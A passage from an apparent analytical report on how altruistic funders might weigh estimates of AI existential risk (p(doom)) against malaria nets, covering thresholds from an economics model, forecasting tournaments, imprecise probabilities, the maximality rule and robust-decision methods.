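In Shulman's example of racing, quite a small difference in the risk can determine whether a grant does more good than harm. Suppose a grant would help a careful AI developer stay ahead of a reckless rival. This lowers by 2 percentage points the chance that the rival uses AGI to seize permanent power, but the hurry raises the risk of losing control of AGI by a fifth. The two effects are equal if that risk starts at 10%. At 5%, it rises by 1 point and the grant does more good than harm, but at 20%, it rises by 4 points and the grant makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

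Putera wanted Shulman to supply thresholds like this, and offered some made-up examples. Below 2%, a country might race with less concern about accidents. Between 2% and 10%, it would race only as a last resort, and above 10% it definitely shouldn't race. Shulman's reply contained no such figures.

*The Economics of p(doom)* does calculate thresholds, though for a different choice. It imagines a benevolent planner who decides for everyone whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI takes over all the important decisions and either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by up to 40% a year, with 30% in the main case. The planner should go ahead if

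(1 − risk of extinction) × value of the AI future > value of the ordinary future

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives, which the model describes with a number called θ. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so there is no limit to what growth can achieve. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. (Economists call θ relative risk aversion. It comes from the falling value of wealth, so it differs from the extra weight on bad outcomes in Pettigrew's argument.) With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the limits are:

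| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

A planner with a θ of 1.5 or 2 should refuse at any risk from 1% to 99%, as harsimony suggests. Other growth and discount rates don't change this, since the limit for a θ of 1.5 stays between 0.05% and 0.3% across all the combinations in the paper. For a θ of 1, the limit ranges from 5.5% to 91%, so the planner needs a fairly good estimate of the risk. The main figure of 45% falls between the 10–25% heads of leading AI companies have mentioned and the roughly 50% the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given.

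Most measurements of θ are above 1, which favours the strict limits. But those limits also assume that people are already very well off. The model measures consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which life is no better than death. The published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If θ is 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring, so a gamble on more wealth could gain them almost nothing.

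That ratio seems far too high. It implies that someone who consumes $47,000 a year would find life worthless only if their consumption fell to $1 a year, and nobody could live on that. For a θ of 1.5, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 6% if today's consumption is 100 times the minimum, and to about 20% if it is ten times the minimum. Plausible values can put the threshold inside harsimony's range even for the more cautious planner.

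The planner chooses between building AI now and never building it, but funders are more likely to be asked to support a delay, which the same model can evaluate. Suppose θ is 1, growth is 30%, the discount rate is 3%, and ordinary growth continues during the delay. If the risk is 1%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the whole risk. If the risk is 10%, the delay has to lower it by about 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, and if the risk is 30%, half a point is enough. At 50%, the delay is worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer, because the planner would rather not build it at all. A funder who accepts these inputs and is considering a campaign for a one-year pause should want to know whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 30%, and how much safer a year of work would make AI.

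### God's coin

A high baseline risk can't by itself justify a donation. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or hell on tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is only a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he can do it, but he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. But that 50% doesn't make it any more likely that he can control the coin.

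The 50% baseline risk is no reason to hand over a wallet, because the stranger is so unlikely to change it. People who defend AI safety by saying that p(doom) is high make the same mistake of citing the size of the risk instead of the chance of reducing it. Thornley still thinks that donors have a reasonable chance of making a difference, because the situation is unsettled and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. That makes their influence more plausible than the stranger's power over the coin, but being connected to a president through four people doesn't give a donor much power over policy.

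Readers replied that the stranger in the story either fixes the coin or does nothing, while AI safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely. Many people in the field think some respected projects are making it more likely, but disagree about which ones.

The baseline risk matters again here because it limits how much worse a failed project can make things. Suppose a bold political campaign is equally likely to halve the odds of catastrophe or to double them. If the risk starts at 10%, it becomes either 5.3% or 18.2%. The average is 11.7%, so the campaign does harm in expectation. If the risk starts at 90%, it becomes either 81.8% or 94.7%. The average is 88.3%, so the same campaign does good in expectation. The campaign lowers the expected risk only when the baseline is above 50%. This might explain some of the arguments between pessimists and optimists about drastic measures, even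 when they agree about how likely the measures are to backfire.

### Equal numbers, different beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, wishes people would stop asking for p(doom). He thinks the figure has become a kind of astrological sign. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that it is not conditional on any action and that people who give the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen. He adds that most people lack the training in calibration to express such a number meaningfully.

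For a funder, the missing action is the most serious of these complaints. Suppose one adviser thinks the risk is 40% if governments do nothing and 5% if they impose strict controls, and is 90% sure that they will impose them. Her p(doom) is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

Another adviser also puts the risk at 8.5%, but thinks it is the same whatever governments do. A campaign that makes controls 1 percentage point more likely lowers the risk by 0.35 points if the first adviser is right, but does not change it if the second is right. The funder cannot learn about this difference from the two estimates alone.

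Scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* show how people with different models of the risk can arrive at similar probabilities of catastrophe. The paper calculates p(doom) from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are harmful from the start, and, if they aren't, that they later become harmful in a way nobody can correct. Someone who puts each of these at 50% has a p(doom) of 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, gives a takeover an 80% chance and puts the last two at 10% each has a p(doom) of 15%.

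Those two figures look alike, but the first person puts the chance that an AI takeover would end in catastrophe at 75%, and the second at only 19%. If every catastrophe happened at once, they would fall on opposite sides of the 45% limit, so the first should oppose building the AI and the second should support it. The second person, whose overall figure is lower, is also much more confident that the AI will arrive.

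Yudkowsky suggests asking instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. The answers might be more useful to a funder choosing projects, but readers found problems with this question too. It leaves open who would carry out the policy, and there may be several sufficient policies, none of them necessary. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, but most grants can only lower the risk. One reader, who works on preventing AI takeover, prefers to estimate the probability of a bad outcome given particular facts about AI and a particular plan for dealing with it. Those estimates are much closer to what a funder needs to work out the difference a grant makes.

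Some people decline to give a figure. Neel Nanda, whose estimate in 2022 was 10% to 20%, later told an interviewer that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer. He thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implied that they mattered more than they do.

The usual defence of p(doom) is that it quickly exposes large disagreements. People use "unlikely" for anything from one chance in three to one in a million, so a number, or better still a range, makes their views easier to compare. The same reader who prefers conditional estimates thinks it would be crazy never to state an overall probability of AI takeover when discussing the risk. Published estimates differ enough for the comparison to be useful. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 0.38% for superforecasters and over 95% for Yudkowsky.

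Two of those three are below harsimony's 1%, so harsimony's argument applies only after funders have settled one of their largest disagreements. On Lifland's assumption about what AI safety work achieves, a donor who counts only people alive today should buy nets if the risk is 0.38% and fund AI safety if it is 5%. Two donors with those estimates might both call the risk "serious", and comparing numbers would show them that they disagree. Donors who both say 20% may still disagree about what to fund, and they will have to ask each other what they think would lower the risk.

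## When no single number can be defended

An estimate of a catastrophe's probability usually rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began running in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that could consume the Earth. Physicists who studied the danger found no significant risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what probability of catastrophe readers should infer from such a report, given that its argument could be wrong.

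Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we have to add the risk that remains if it isn't:

probability of disaster = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the possible flaw adds 1 in 10 million to the total risk. That makes the total about a hundred times the report's figure of 1 in a billion, with 99% of it coming from the possible flaw. With 8 billion lives at stake, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 800. A funder who can save a life with nets for $5,000 should pay up to $40,000 to have the experiment called off if the report's figure is right, and up to about $4 million if the corrected figure is right.

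The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists had also made a mistake in arguing that an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Moon and stars have survived. The machine had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't survived. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, but nobody knew that when the machine started running.

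Using several independent arguments for safety can reduce the chance that all of them fail. Physicists who studied the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. They also argued that black holes that didn't decay probably couldn't lose their electric charge, as they would have to do to be dangerous. If both claims were wrong, they argued, cosmic rays would already have created black holes that would have destroyed stars we can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this approach but wanted more work. Even if only one such safety case in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if this one were flawed would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000, and nobody had argued that it was.

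One could object that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can at least describe how it might destroy the world.

The correction matters most when the original estimate is very low, because almost any error then means that the true risk is higher. It could raise or lower an estimate of 10% for AI. If a funder thinks the argument behind that estimate has a 50% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 0.1% if it were, the overall risk is about 5%. To get below 1%, the funder would have to be more than 90% sure that the argument was flawed. Doubt about an alarming argument is therefore a reason to lower the estimate, but not to ignore the argument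 unless the funder is nearly certain that it fails.

The formula also requires the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, which makes the total risk 1 in a million. If the figure were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000.

### A tournament that changed few minds

There is no physical model of the danger from AI, so funders often rely on people's judgement. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, in four stages over four months. Participants had incentives both to predict accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

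The groups' forecasts were far apart at the start and at the end. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for extinction and for catastrophes that people might survive. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the figures for extinction caused by AI, where the experts are AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
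|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Opinions within each group varied even more. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more.

The two medians for AI fall on either side of 0.75%, the break-even risk on Eli Lifland's assumption for a donor who counts only people alive today. A donor who averages them gets 1.7% and funds AI safety. The donor would have to give the superforecasters' median more than about 86% of the weight to prefer nets.

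Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe as 0.1% and the concerned group's as 25%. Much of this disagreement came from general differences in how the participants saw the world, which new facts about AI were unlikely to remove.

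The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Their track records therefore give donors no clear reason to put more weight on one group's forecasts than the other's.

### Forecasts without a method

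Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but still think governments should ignore its numbers. Like Masrani, they object to treating guesses as measurements. A forecaster can usually defend a probability with records of similar events, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable model. Astronomers use both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events and no reliable model. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe present systems, while people are worried about future ones.

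A forecaster's past successes are weak evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate, as the forecasting advocate Linch conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that the first was better. The donor with a 0.75% threshold would therefore fund AI safety every time on the second forecaster's advice and could not realistically discover the bias from that forecaster's record.

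Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, which encourages a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the upper end. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimation but don't examine them, because they think anyone who wants the government to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof.

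That is a reasonable standard for a government. A donor choosing between nets and AI safety has no such default, because an estimate that is too low leads to deaths as surely as one that is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Altruistic funders are private decision makers, so they don't need to convince every reasonable citizen before making a grant. But if they pay for a campaign to restrict AI by law, the government will need a justification that the funder may not have.

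Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on estimates, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and one reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if uncertainty is so great. The defenders add that forecasts of unusual events can be useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that example, because wars have precedents and forecasters soon learned whether they were right. Everyone may need some view of the risk, as the defenders argue, but that doesn't make anyone's view more accurate.

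### A range instead of a number

Lohn explains the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three could be anything. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. You might estimate it at 1 in 3 from the faces you have seen, but the evidence doesn't establish that figure. In the mathematical theory Lohn uses, the lower bound is called *Belief* and the upper bound *Plausibility*. The gap between them measures ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more faces.

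An AI expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence that the risk is close to that, or hardly any evidence. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as what the probability is. A funder could use the answers to judge how much there might be to learn, but not to decide what to fund in the meantime.

If the evidence does not single out one probability, a person can have an *imprecise credence*, a range or set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. This differs from being unsure which value is right and taking an average, because averaging requires deciding how much weight each value deserves, and the evidence may not determine those weights. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes having an imprecise credence as suspending judgement.

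Suppose a $10 million project to prevent extinction might do anything from raising the risk by 1 in 10 million to lowering it by 1 in a million. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the expected result lies between 800 lives lost and 8,000 saved. Spending the same money on nets would save 2,000. Because the project's range includes values both above and below 2,000, the funder can't simply choose the option with the higher expected value, and the choice depends on how the funder treats the range.

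| Method | Extinction project | Nets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the midpoint | 3,600 lives | 2,000 lives | Project |
| Assume the worst | −800 | 2,000 | Nets |
| Maximality rule | −800 to 8,000 | 2,000 | Either |

A funder who takes the midpoint is again using one number, and the result depends on how optimistic the upper end is. If the project could lower the risk by at most 1 in 2 million, the midpoint would be 1,600 lives and the funder would choose the nets.

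A funder who assumes the worst never has to defend the upper end of the range, because it doesn't affect their choice. They would choose nets even if the project might save 8 million people. They would also rather leave the money in the bank than fund the project, since doing nothing causes no deaths directly. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) thinks rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

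Under the *maximality rule*, a funder must reject an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every admissible probability. The project does better than nets at one end of the range and worse at the other, so the funder may choose either. The rule does exclude some grants. If another charity would save 1,900 lives with the same money, the funder has to reject it, because nets do better whatever the truth about extinction. But the rule doesn't settle the choice between nets and the project, even if one of them improves slightly. If nets saved 2,100 people instead of 2,000, the funder could still choose either.

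The rule also has odd results when a funder makes decisions one after another. Suppose one grant saves 1,500 lives if advanced AI is easy to control and causes 1,000 deaths if it is hard, and another does the reverse. Together they save a net 500 lives either way. A funder whose credence in "easy" runs from 30% to 70% may decline the first grant, because at 30% its expected effect is harmful. The funder may later decline the second because its expected effect is harmful at 70%, and so miss the chance to save 500 lives for certain. (This example adapts a pair of bets that Mogensen discusses.) A foundation can avoid the problem by judging the two grants as a package.

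It is harder to decide where the range should begin and end, and a funder who adopts a range to avoid defending a single number may still have to defend those endpoints. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone whose probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk runs from 45% to 65%. If the pause would raise or lower the risk by the same amount, the rule lets this person support it, oppose it or ignore it. If the range started at 51%, they would have to support it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible probabilities, so a verdict that depends on exactly where the line is drawn looks arbitrary.

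### Malaria nets or a day as Batman's sidekick

So far this report has treated the number of people saved by the nets as definite. Mogensen argues that a donor who counts the far future cannot say whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, so $10 million could pay for some 1,300 wishes or for nets that save 2,000 lives. Most people who give to charity to do as much good as possible think the nets are obviously better.

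But saving children has indirect effects. The population may grow because more of them survive, or shrink because parents who expect their children to live have fewer. Studies differ on which effect is larger. A larger population could produce more inventions and put more strain on the environment, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. If 10¹⁵ future lives are at stake, nets that raise that risk by 2 in a trillion lose as many expected lives as they save. Mogensen thinks our evidence is too poor to rule out such effects. If he is right, Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value under some admissible probabilities, and a donor may choose it under the maximality rule.

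He expects the same result for projects that aim directly at the far future, because there is so little evidence about whether they work. The rule would therefore allow a donor who accepts his premises to buy nets, grant wishes or fund AI safety.

A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one admissible probability. This might exclude Make-A-Wish, because if the nets did harm by increasing the population, a family planning programme would presumably do more good than granting wishes. Mogensen isn't sure that the stricter rule preserves the usual ranking, since the donor would need good evidence that the programme worked and had no serious side effects.

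He admits that he can't prove a rational person's range must be so wide, and he relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while taking both the far future and our ignorance seriously.

Donors who count only people alive today have less to worry about. To cancel out the 2,000 lives the nets save, $10 million of nets would have to raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 4 million, which is very hard to believe. The nets' indirect effects on people alive today are uncertain, but researchers can study at least some of them. For these donors, ignorance is a much bigger problem for the extinction project than for the nets.

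### Which probabilities are reasonable?

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish Mogensen's problem from a simpler one. Mogensen retells a story in which a boy named Johann Kühberger rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Any rescue might save a future dictator or someone who would stop one. The rescuer has no more reason to expect one than the other, so these possibilities plausibly cancel in expected value. Greaves and MacAskill think the same is true of everyday decisions. A donor who funds AI safety, however, has a specific reason to expect the money to help, because the work aims to make AI safer.

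In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary, but they answer that a credence can be unreasonable even if nobody has a conclusive argument against it. They don't think a reasonable range of probabilities would include any on which bed nets do more good than AI safety work, though they are less sure of this than that a single credence favoring nets would be unreasonable.

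Their real disagreement with Mogensen is about how much the evidence rules out. He finds it intuitive that it leaves nearly everything open, while they think it excludes the most pessimistic views. More arithmetic won't resolve this. The funding decision now depends on the width of the donor's range instead of a single probability of catastrophe, and that width is no easier to justify.

Donors may also simply dislike unknown odds. Most people would rather bet on an urn that contains 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*, and it seems to favour nets, because their effects are better understood. Greaves and MacAskill think the preference is irrational. Even if it isn't, they argue, an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in how much difference they make. Suppose you already have a bet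 that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from the unknown urn, and you add a second that pays $100 if the ball is black. The second bet is ambiguous by itself, but the two together guarantee you $100.

The distinction can lead two equally cautious funders with the same evidence to make different grants. Suppose the baseline risk of extinction might be 1% or 20%, and a $10 million project removes 1/50,000 of it. The project saves 1,600 present lives if the risk is 1% and 32,000 if it is 20%. A funder who wants the largest guaranteed impact chooses nets, which save 2,000 in both cases. A funder who wants to make the worst case less bad chooses the project, because it saves 16 times as many people as nets do if the risk is 20%.

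### Ignoring the very distant future

In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) says he thinks it is better not to estimate effects more than a billion years from now. Longtermists he met in Oxford agreed that such estimates deserve very little weight, but thought a careful person could still use them. He gives three reasons against trying.

Schwitzgebel argues that considering the billion-year future may not be worth even a millisecond of thought if it improves a decision by only a quadrillionth of a life, as one of his estimates suggests. It can also introduce errors. Someone who consults a horoscope after weighing the ordinary evidence can only make the decision worse. Estimates of the very distant future may contain slightly more information than a horoscope, but people will find it hard to give them only the tiny weight they deserve. Complicated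 reasoning also makes it easier to rationalise what we already wanted to do. Finally, thinking on this scale might encourage authoritarian fantasies or indifference to people who are suffering now. Schwitzgebel calls this last point highly speculative, and accepts that such thinking might also make people more sympathetic to distant others.

The argument about error is the most useful to a funder, because it concerns which habit leads to better grants over time. It also gives no reason to ignore effects within the next thousand years. Shivani's $10,000 gift to AI safety lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. On the 2019 figures, 10 billion people are born each century. If she counts only the next ten centuries, and assumes that civilisation lasts that long if it avoids this catastrophe, 100 billion future lives are at stake. Her gift then saves about 10 people, compared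 with just under three if she spent it on nets. AI safety is still the better choice, but by a factor of less than four instead of 35,000. A donor who takes Schwitzgebel's advice therefore has more reason to care about the exact size of the effect.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities covers only the outcomes the funder has considered. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. They would not have thought of the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something just as important.

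Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can add a *catchall*, a single entry for everything we haven't thought of. Learning what it contains might change our decision, but so might learning any other fact, and we can still act reasonably on what we know now.

Recent critics object that an entry without a value does not help, and that we can't simply give it a value of zero. Suppose the known effects of a project are worth 5,000 lives, and there is a 10% chance that something unforeseen will determine the result instead. The project is then worth

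0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × (value of the unforeseen result)

If the unforeseen result could be anything from 100,000 lives lost to 100,000 saved, the total lies between −5,500 and 14,500. To prefer the project to 2,000 lives saved by nets, the funder has to expect the unforeseen result to be no worse than 25,000 lives lost, on average. (Nets could have unforeseen results too, which makes the comparison even less certain.)

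A funder can sometimes estimate that average from experience, for example by looking at how often the unexpected effects of past health programmes helped or harmed. This is much harder for attempts to influence the distant future, since nobody has yet seen how one turned out. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on unawareness, favours imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule. If the catchall's range is wide enough, the rule again permits almost any choice.

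The critics have shown that "something else" is not a neutral entry, but not that it always matters. For example, a funder comparing two virus detection networks may have no reason to expect worse unforeseen effects from one than from the other, and can then choose the one that detects more viruses.

### Choosing the scenarios

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Analysts use similar methods for other problems, such as planning for floods or droughts when nobody can agree on the odds. They compare options in many scenarios and look for a *robust* one, meaning one that turns out acceptably in all or most of them. This seems to offer funders a way to choose without probabilities.

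The table shows three invented $10 million grants in three scenarios. The virus detection project saves lives even when existential risk is negligible, because it also catches ordinary outbreaks.

| Lives saved | Negligible risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Virus detection | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| AI safety | 0 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

If a grant must save at least 1,000 people in every scenario, the funder can choose nets or virus detection, but not AI safety, which saves nobody when the risk is negligible. The negligible-risk scenario therefore rules out AI safety, however unlikely that scenario is. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether policies should be helpful if the risk is high.

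Another method is to choose the grant whose largest *regret* is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a grant achieves and what the best grant would have achieved in the same scenario. The largest regret is 38,000 lives for nets, 34,000 for virus detection and 2,000 for AI safety, so the funder chooses AI safety. If the funder deletes the high-risk scenario, the largest regrets are 2,000 for nets, 1,000 for virus detection and 2,000 for AI safety, so the funder chooses virus detection. The funder states no probability in either case, but deleting a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including it gives it full influence even if it has one chance in a billion.

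Counting the scenarios in which each grant is best doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats all the scenarios as equally likely. A funder can then change the answer just by describing one scenario in more detail. AI safety is the best grant in two of the three scenarios, but if we divide the negligible-risk scenario into one where AI progress stops, one where it is slow and one where AI turns out to be easy to control, nets become the best grant in three of five.

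These methods still require less of a funder than estimating a precise probability, because deciding whether a scenario is worth considering is easier than deciding whether its chance is 3% or 0.38%. They also help a funder find the probability at which the better choice changes. In the table, AI safety saves more people in expectation than nets if the high-risk scenario has more than a 5% chance, even if the moderate-risk one has no chance. A funder who is confident that the chance is above 5% can therefore choose between those two grants without knowing whether it is 10% or 40%.
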